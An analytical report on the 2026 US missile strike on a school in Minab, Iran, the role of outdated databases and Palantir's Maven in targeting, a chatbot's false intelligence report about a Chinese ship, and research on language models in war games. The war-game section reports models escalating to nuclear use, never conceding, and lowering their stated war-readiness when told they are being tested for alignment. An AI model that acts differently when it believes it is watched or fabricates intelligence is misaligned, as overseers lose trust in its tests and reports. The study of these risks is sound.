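The Israeli military used software in Gaza to find new targets, but the building that US forces hit in the Iranian city of Minab had been in an American target database for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times. American records still described the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's forces.

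Almost everything published about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026, although officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. Some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry but could share only part of what they knew. They described an old record, a rushed review and too much reliance on AI tools. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

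### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and called their parents, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives aged six and seven, who told him their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

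*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from the town. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). An active base would explain why Centcom, which carried out the attack, was interested in the area, but not why American records counted the school as part of the base.

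Counts of the dead differ. The Associated Press reports that the group Airwars spent months matching names and identified 157 victims, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. In April, the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and one teacher's unborn child, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian state media have given figures as high as 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN story *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. The counts by Airwars and the prosecutor are the most detailed and nearly agree, which makes the highest figures doubtful.

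### How the school stayed on file as a naval base

The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images and officials' accounts give this history:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2013 | The building is part of the Guard's compound |
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the base |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances are complete |
| 2018 | An image shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings |
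| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site |
| 2019 onwards | Several more reviews of the building leave the database unchanged |
| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of children in the yard |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven, Centcom's targeting software, as a Guard facility |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit |

The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that watchtowers had also disappeared and that the school had three public entrances. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the changes subtle. Someone looking at a single image might well have missed them, but they were much easier to see with an old image and a new one side by side.

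The analyst noticed the error in 2019, seven years before the strike, and wrote a remark about it in a digital intelligence tool, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The tool had no link to the official database that everyone else used, so the remark could not correct the record there and never reached the commanders.

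The official record was in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. It holds intelligence on installations and forces worldwide. It is also the national database for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as hospitals and schools. GAO, the congressional auditor, said in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with MARS, a more automated system, but is years behind schedule, so both systems are in use and MIDB remains the authoritative source.

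The same database holds both kinds of list, so a planner who checked the building against the no-strike list would have been relying on the same source that had mislabeled it. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the no-strike list was out of date. Cuts to the office then stopped its work on updating the list.

It is still unclear why the later reviews changed nothing. The blogger dolos guesses in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that MIDB had one entry for the whole compound. If so, a reviewer who saw that the base was still in use could have confirmed the entry without noticing that a corner of the compound had become a school. Early accounts also disagree about how the building was labeled. One person told reporters in March that it was on file as a factory, while another knew only of an arms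 depot target in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Old entries were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data on places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand targets there using new satellite images. Updating the critical information took more than a year. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases. According to the New York Times, the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

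### Maven and the list for the first day

Centcom planned the attack with Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which Shanahan led. The system combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders and covers work from targeting to commanding operations. Albergotti describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging within a single program. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and help match them with munitions and fuel. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. In terms of the four functions of automation, Maven gathers and analyses a lot of information and makes some suggestions, but does not fire weapons.

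The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list because it could disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The Minab site was entered into Maven with other possible targets and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear how much of that recommendation came from the software and how much from a planner. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose the weapons. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target.

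In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and judge how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. According to Defense One (2026), Cooper said AI could help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

Planners could have used the saved hours to check targets. If a careful check of one target against a recent image and a public map takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. This is a rough estimate, and some sites would need much longer, but an organisation of Centcom's size could manage the work.

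The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials said this approach left less time to settle the target list. The New Indian Express adds that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had only days to assess and approve the targets. Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps. The administration chose this pace, which software made possible.

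### The reviews before the strike

A proposed target normally goes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target developers, lawyers and commanders before a launch crew receives it. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the site's military label stayed high from stage to stage. DIA supplied the label to Centcom, whose officers used DIA's outdated data to produce the missiles' coordinates. Those officers were responsible for checking what DIA sent them. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA information with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but the New York Times notes that people sometimes skip this step in the opening days of a war.

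CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed database alerts warning that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a second-hand summary of CNN's reporting, says that both MIDB and MARS carried such alerts and that a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

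An alert of this kind means that a target's record is old, but the record may be correct. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert, a commander could not tell from it which of them had become schools. It was still a good reason to check each site again, and the commanders had the authority to require this. The machine gave a relevant warning and the people with formal control over the decision set it aside, which is the opposite of following its advice too readily.

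Analysts were updating records before the war but could not finish in time. According to Harici, they started with moving targets and sites that threatened US forces, and gave fixed facilities a lower priority. That order makes sense for keeping coordinates correct, since a missile launcher may have moved. But a building's use can also change, and an outdated record may not show that.

Target vetting was optional under joint doctrine. Vetting would include any new images and any disagreement among analysts about what the target was, so the 2019 remark might have come up. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom did vet targets before the operation, but the inquiry has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedures.

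Former military leaders told Albergotti that people would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. The tool best suited to finding a new wall or playground therefore runs only after a person becomes suspicious, and the reviewers had little reason to be, because their file listed the site as a naval base.

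### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The Biden administration had built up teams for this work after the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, and the number of staff across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

The second reason officials gave was a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations, so even a full team might have been left out. The review was not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. It covered where civilians lived and worked near a target, whether any were likely to be present, and how to attack with less risk to them.

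The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school, but there is some reason to think it would have. Most of the other reviewers were checking whether the site was a valid target, and the file already listed it as one. Someone mapping the civilians around a naval base has to look for schools, and this one operated openly enough that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But one person could not have done this for a thousand targets in a few days, and even ten people would have had to choose which targets to check.

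### What staff expected Maven to flag

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on a target, but the officials did not know why. If staff assumed the record was current because Maven had not flagged it, they made an error of omission, like the students who missed events that their flight-simulator aid did not flag.

The published evidence supports only part of that explanation. It shows what some staff believed, but not that a particular analyst skipped checking the Minab site because Maven had raised no concern. The explanation also has to fit CNN's report that the databases did carry warnings. Perhaps those warnings did not appear in Maven, or perhaps senior commanders saw them and the staff who worked in Maven did not. Either would be a serious design fault, because a person who sees no warning cannot tell whether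 the software has checked the date of a record or is unable to check it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that people who use tools like Maven often develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

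Palantir's reply is reasonable about the wrong label, which the company did not write, but less convincing about users' expectation that Maven would detect old records. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, and some of its employees keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters, so the company was well placed to learn what users thought Maven did. Centcom was even better placed, and its commanders could have told staff plainly that Maven was not built to detect old records, as the Army could have told Patriot crews before 2003 that their software misclassified tracks.

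### Independent and shared checks

A target that passes many reviews seems safer than one that passes a single review. How much safer it is depends on whether the reviewers use different evidence. Suppose that four reviewers each catch half of all wrong targets, and that their chances of catching an error are independent. The share of errors that gets through is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent

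Now suppose that all four read the same database entry, and that nothing in the entry shows it to be wrong. Each of them will find the target consistent with the record, and nearly all errors will get through. Real reviews fall somewhere in between. If a share *s* of the errors is invisible to anyone who reads only the record, and the four reviewers catch half of the rest independently, the share that gets through is

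*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.0625

An army worried about this could add a fifth review. The table compares a fifth reviewer who reads the same record with one who uses outside evidence, such as a new satellite image, and catches half of all the remaining errors.

| Errors invisible in the record | Get through four reviews | After a fifth review of the record | After a fifth review with outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
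| None | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 53% | 52% | 27% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When most errors can't be seen in the record, having another person review it does almost nothing to catch them. Looking at the site once is more useful than any number of approvals based on the record.

Checks that rely on the same record can also make people too confident. Suppose one record in 100 is wrong. A lawyer who receives a file after three reviews, and assumes that each independently caught half of the remaining errors, will put the chance of a mistake at about one in 800. If all three reviewers relied on the same record and could not have caught an error in it, the chance is still one in 100. This may help explain the high confidence at Minab. Each person who accepted the label gave the next person another reason to accept it, although nobody had added any evidence.

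The numbers are invented, and the reviews at Minab did not all depend equally on the database. Imagery specialists, for example, were able to look at the site itself. According to the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials were using imagery seven years old. But pictures from 2018 onwards showed play markings on the ground, so old imagery alone does not explain why nobody recognised the site as a school.

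### How much did AI contribute?

In the weeks after the strike, officials and former officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data programs were at fault, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. They compared the mistake to ordinary human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources said the same and blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. The school's location now looks like a smaller part of the explanation, since DIA's data labelled the school building itself as a target.

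A strong precedent supports the view that this could have happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and given the US military the wrong targeting data. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much other work.

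Bloomberg's later sources gave AI a larger role, naming overreliance on it as one of several contributing factors. Their account deserves more weight than the March comments because they took part in the inquiry and spoke after investigators submitted their findings in April. They do not contradict the earlier sources on the origin of the error. People wrote the label and failed to correct it. Maven helped them handle many more targets in the time available, and some of them seem to have trusted it to find problems it did not check for.

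It is uncertain whether the school would have been hit without Maven. A shorter target list might have left it out, but the Guard's navy was a high priority, so the site could easily have been on a list of 200. With fewer targets, though, staff would have had more time for each. AI's effect on the whole campaign is easier to see. If a fixed share of the entries in a database are wrong, an army makes more mistaken strikes when it works through more of the database in a day. If one target in 200 is wrong and no review catches it, an opening day with 200 targets includes one mistaken strike on average, and a day with 1,000 includes five.

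Software could also have prevented the disaster. Albergotti argues that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintained the list, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for a system with access to public sources and instructions to look for reasons not to strike. Maven was not given that task and, so far as anyone has shown, was not responsible for it. Shanahan, who favours a balance between people and machines, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

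### The investigations

American forces usually assess a strike in three stages. The first two cover whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did. According to Cohen, these were finished within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the available intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered this stage. Sources told Cohen that this was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and that Centcom had "locked down" interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. A US official replied that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

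That inquiry is an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, which Lawfare describes as fact-finding ordered by a commander. Cooper appointed a general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted his findings in April, and Centcom then kept the report for further review. One official attributed the delay to the number of failures involved and how far back they went. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month.

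President Donald Trump has repeatedly cast doubt on American responsibility. In July he said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened, though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not a "blameless mistake". A United Nations fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure went beyond negligence.

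In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay this by saying the report is not complete.

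The strike also became part of an attempt to remove Hegseth. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, accused him in articles of impeachment of ignoring laws meant to limit civilian casualties, and the September version named the school. Massie introduced updated articles in November, according to CBS News' *Hegseth to hold Pentagon briefing amid renewed impeachment bid, Iran conflict*. Prothom Alo's *US House blocks bid to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* reports that the House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, a step Massie warned would defeat them. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could try again to impeach Hegseth, or press harder for the report.

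### Checks added since

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon introduced a project that uses AI agents to help find such errors. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, with new guidance on reducing civilian injuries and on criteria for identifying a target.

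If the new function searches only the official database, it will find contradictions within the record but miss an error that the record repeats consistently. It could have flagged the school if it had been able to search the analyst's 2019 remark or a public map. Linking the databases would also help, both for the function and for the people who use the databases.

A check that compares old and new images would produce many false positives, because military bases change too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian, and a program flags 9 of them along with 200 real bases that have new sheds or fences. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged sites would be civilian. But at 15 minutes per site, ten analysts could review all 209 in a little over five hours. They would find 9 of the 10 mistakes with about a fifth of the work of checking every site by hand.

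The new function may also strengthen the expectation that misled staff, because Maven now does check for stale intelligence. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the wrong records, and that analysts used to catch half. If analysts stop looking for such errors themselves, 20 per cent will get through, down from 50 per cent before. That falls to 10 per cent if they keep looking and their mistakes are independent of the software's.

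## The chatbot report about a Chinese ship

The false label on the school in Minab was years old when the missiles hit. During the same war, a chatbot generated a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials found the mistake. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary prose using a *language model*, software that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which.

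### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews's summary, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot in the spring about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

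Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's part in it.

CNN's sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. Other outlets repeated the story, but they rely on CNN, so they don't confirm it. Some details have changed in the retelling. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, for example, calls the supposed components "nuclear arms" in its headline. The claim that the report almost started a war is one source's opinion. China might have answered a boarding with a diplomatic protest or with force.

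Accounts differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express writes that the analyst entered it along with the public information. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot itself combined public information with intelligence held by the government. If so, it probably had access to secret databases, which would suggest a government system. If the analyst supplied the material, the tool could have been a commercial product, and using it could also have been a security breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so a government system would not necessarily have been more accurate.

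Several other gaps make it hard to judge what went wrong:

| Not publicly known | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the ship was carrying | If the cargo resembled nuclear equipment, a person might have made the same mistake |
| What the analyst asked | A question that mentions nuclear weapons makes an answer about them more likely |
| Who reviewed the report before it went out | A missing check and a failed check need different remedies |
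| How officials found the error | A routine check would probably work again, but one person's hunch might not |

The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake, but Keating writes that nobody outside knows how it came to light.

### How a guess became a finished report

A language model builds an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, given the question, any documents supplied and the text so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. These probabilities don't measure whether a claim about a ship's cargo is true. True statements often come out as likely, because the model has learned from many of them and its developers have rewarded correct answers. But where the documents leave a gap, a false statement can fit the surrounding text just as well, and it appears in the same fluent prose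 as a true one, with no sign of doubt. Engineers call such a statement a *hallucination*.

Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both food factories and uranium enrichment plants. A careful analyst would write that the pumps have several uses and that the manifest doesn't show which one applies. A model that has just processed intercepts about Iran's nuclear programme might produce "components for uranium enrichment", because those words often occur together.

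Asking the chatbot to explain its answer is not a reliable check. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier findings that models adjust their answers to a user's beliefs, and that their explanations can leave out the cues that affected an answer. An analyst who already suspected the ship could therefore have received agreement and a plausible reason for it.

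The analyst's second use of AI, to rewrite the chatbot's answer in the standard report format, hid the weakness of the first. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable. When a person had to write every such report, the report was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the sources. AI can now produce one without anyone doing so. The rewriting may also have removed any doubts in the chatbot's first answer, but neither text is public.

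Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always hidden uncertainty and failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of its origins. The analyst could have written a false report by hand, but would probably have had to spend longer with the manifest.

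An accurate label would have read "machine-generated, unverified". Suppose 90 per cent of standard reports on ships' cargoes are right, but only 60 per cent of unchecked chatbot answers are. A commander who will order a boarding only if a report is at least 80 per cent likely to be right should act on a standard report but not on a labelled chatbot answer. Without the label, the commander would take the chatbot answer for a standard report and order the boarding.

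Unlabelled chatbot answers also make the properly checked reports less useful. If a third of the reports in the standard format are really unchecked chatbot answers, the share that is right falls to

(2/3 × 90) + (1/3 × 60) = 80 per cent

A commander who knows this has to doubt every report a little, because nothing shows which ones deserve it.

A label on the whole document would still be a weak safeguard. The word "Verify" beside every prompt had no effect on Skitka's students, and once most reports involve AI, a general label will no longer distinguish the doubtful ones. It would be better to label the claim itself, for example by noting that a chatbot identified the cargo from line 14 of the manifest and that no person has checked the line. Someone could then check it. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day, so officers can often wait hours for an answer, unlike a Patriot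 crew with a minute to decide.

### Chatbots for three million people

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" for the Pentagon. According to Hindustan Times, the memo announcing it called for giving the department's three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Hegseth said the strategy would remove bureaucratic barriers and encourage experiments.

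He had also launched GenAI.mil, a platform that he said would let personnel "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse images at unprecedented speed, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for research and to format a document, but it is not clear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used the platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts.

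At that scale, even rare errors could affect many documents. If staff enter 20 million prompts, and a hypothetical one in 100,000 leads to a false statement in an official document, 200 documents would be affected. Many prompts probably concern routine office work, but one of CNN's sources said hallucinations had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

US officials told CNN that parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that a source familiar with military policy saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. A report that could send troops onto a foreign ship had no agreed minimum check. Differences between tasks, such as checking a translated intercept and checking a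 budget, may justify some variety in standards, but they don't explain the lack of a minimum.

Some intelligence officials said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Others thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are only impressions, and experienced people can also be too trusting, as the airline pilots were when they shut down a healthy engine in a simulator.

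### War games played by language models

Researchers have mostly tested which actions language models choose in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), models made military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations named after colours, and another model generated the consequences of each move. All five models tested escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base, which its developers had not trained to follow human preferences, gave as its reasoning for one full nuclear attack, "I just want to have peace in the world."

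Those models are now old. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer ones, and three further experiments followed in 2026.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes randomly replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

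At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

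The last column is easy to misread. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but never chose it. Both times, an accident pushed an already extreme nuclear move to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war once.

No model made a concession in 329 turns, although eight of the options were concessions, from minor ones to surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

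Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. They had fictional states and rules for winning, and some of the aggression was scripted. One leader's profile included a high tolerance for risk, and one scenario included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. When Claude escalated in that scenario, its stated reasons repeated the warning. Payne also did not run the same games with human players for comparison.

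A different test produced far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Half the scenarios concerned a crisis in which the model had to recommend one of five options:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
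- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

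1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

So a model that looks restrained in single answers could still start a nuclear exchange in almost half of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and from Payne's setup, in which a model could see that it was losing ground to an opponent turn after turn.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

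The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers on average for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since real states have different nuclear policies.

Chupilkin's September 2026 experiment casts doubt on how well any such test predicts ordinary use. He asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. In half of the 12,800 trials he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." With it, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating dropped.

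The added sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. Civilian deaths ranked higher because the chance of success and domestic support counted for less; on average, the relative weight of civilian deaths hardly changed. A buyer who tested a model openly for safety could therefore be misled about both how readily it recommends war and what its recommendations depend on. However, the sentence was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin did not test subtler hints.

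### What the games can show about staff work

War games are most relevant to a headquarters that asks a chatbot for courses of action. They suggest that the choice of model and the wording of the question can both change the advice. On a third of the crisis prompts in Jensen and colleagues' test, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one. An officer who asked only once would not see that variation. Asking several times is an easy way to expose an unstable answer, though it won't expose a mistake the model repeats every time.

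The war games are much less informative about the Chinese ship. Nothing in CNN's reporting suggests that the analyst asked the chatbot whether to board. The chatbot supplied a supposed fact, and people decided what to do about it, as they would have with the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. In the games, the researchers supplied the facts and the models chose the action, so a model could recommend restraint in every game and still misread a manifest.

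The games also leave out the staff, so no commander read a model's advice, questioned the officer who brought it, or asked for the original intelligence. Jensen and colleagues list requests for more information among the actions missing from their fixed options. Such a request was the most useful thing anyone could have done about the ship. When they reran some prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of the crisis answers, often proposing a combination of the listed options or attaching conditions.

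Human judgment would also be needed as a baseline. Both Payne and Jensen's team cite a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. But the experiment again compared what they decided, not how they read evidence.

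A test closer to the analyst's work would use manifests whose real cargo the researchers know. They could compare how many errors chatbots, analysts, and analysts using chatbots make in identifying the cargo. They could then have a chatbot turn the answers into standard reports and count how many of the doubts expressed in the answers still appear.

### The case for chatbots in analysis

Officials want these tools because analysts have too much material to read and commanders want answers sooner. Fortune (2024) describes a case from before chatbots in which a Silicon Valley contractor used software to analyse unclassified data on Chinese trafficking in fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The results far exceeded those of human-only analysis. This supports using machines to search large collections of data, but it doesn't measure how accurate a chatbot is, and additional leads are valuable only if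 enough of them are right.

Payne separately argues for using models in war games. They can play thousands of crises, which would be far too expensive with human experts, and planners could use the games to look for weaknesses in an alliance or a deterrence policy. He adds that researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning resembles people's and where it differs. A bad move in a game harms nobody unless planners mistake the result for a forecast.

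A chatbot could have been useful even with the Chinese manifest. The analyst could have asked it to list the civilian uses of each item, or to find the lines that a weapons specialist should read. The specialist reading those lines would notice if an item was harmless, but would not see a dangerous item that the chatbot had missed, so a ship it cleared might still need another check.

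## Rules for systems that advise but do not fire

No rule on autonomous weapons applied to the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, because a chatbot is not a weapon. Most of the detailed rules on military machines cover only weapons, and the few international texts on decision support are not binding. The main binding rule that still applies is the duty under the laws of war to verify a target, which falls on the people planning an attack whatever software they use.

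### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

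A target-ranking program can fall outside this review in two ways. If it runs in a headquarters and is not part of a particular weapon, the directive excludes it, as it does all systems "that are not weapon systems". If it is part of a weapon, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, and so is exempt, as long as an operator selects the targets. The definition expressly allows the software to identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and prioritise the ones selected.

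| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking program in a headquarters | Outside it, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No |
| Ranking software in a missile battery whose operator selects the targets | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised battery that fires automatically at missiles attacking a base | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| Weapon that searches an area and attacks the vehicles it finds | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

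The first row is open to argument. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work. A lawyer could argue that this covers targeting software, but Maven serves many kinds of weapon, and the Navy fired Tomahawks for decades without it, so that would be a hard argument to win. The exemption in the third row depends on what the Pentagon intends a weapon to do, but the Patriots that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 were also there to stop missiles.

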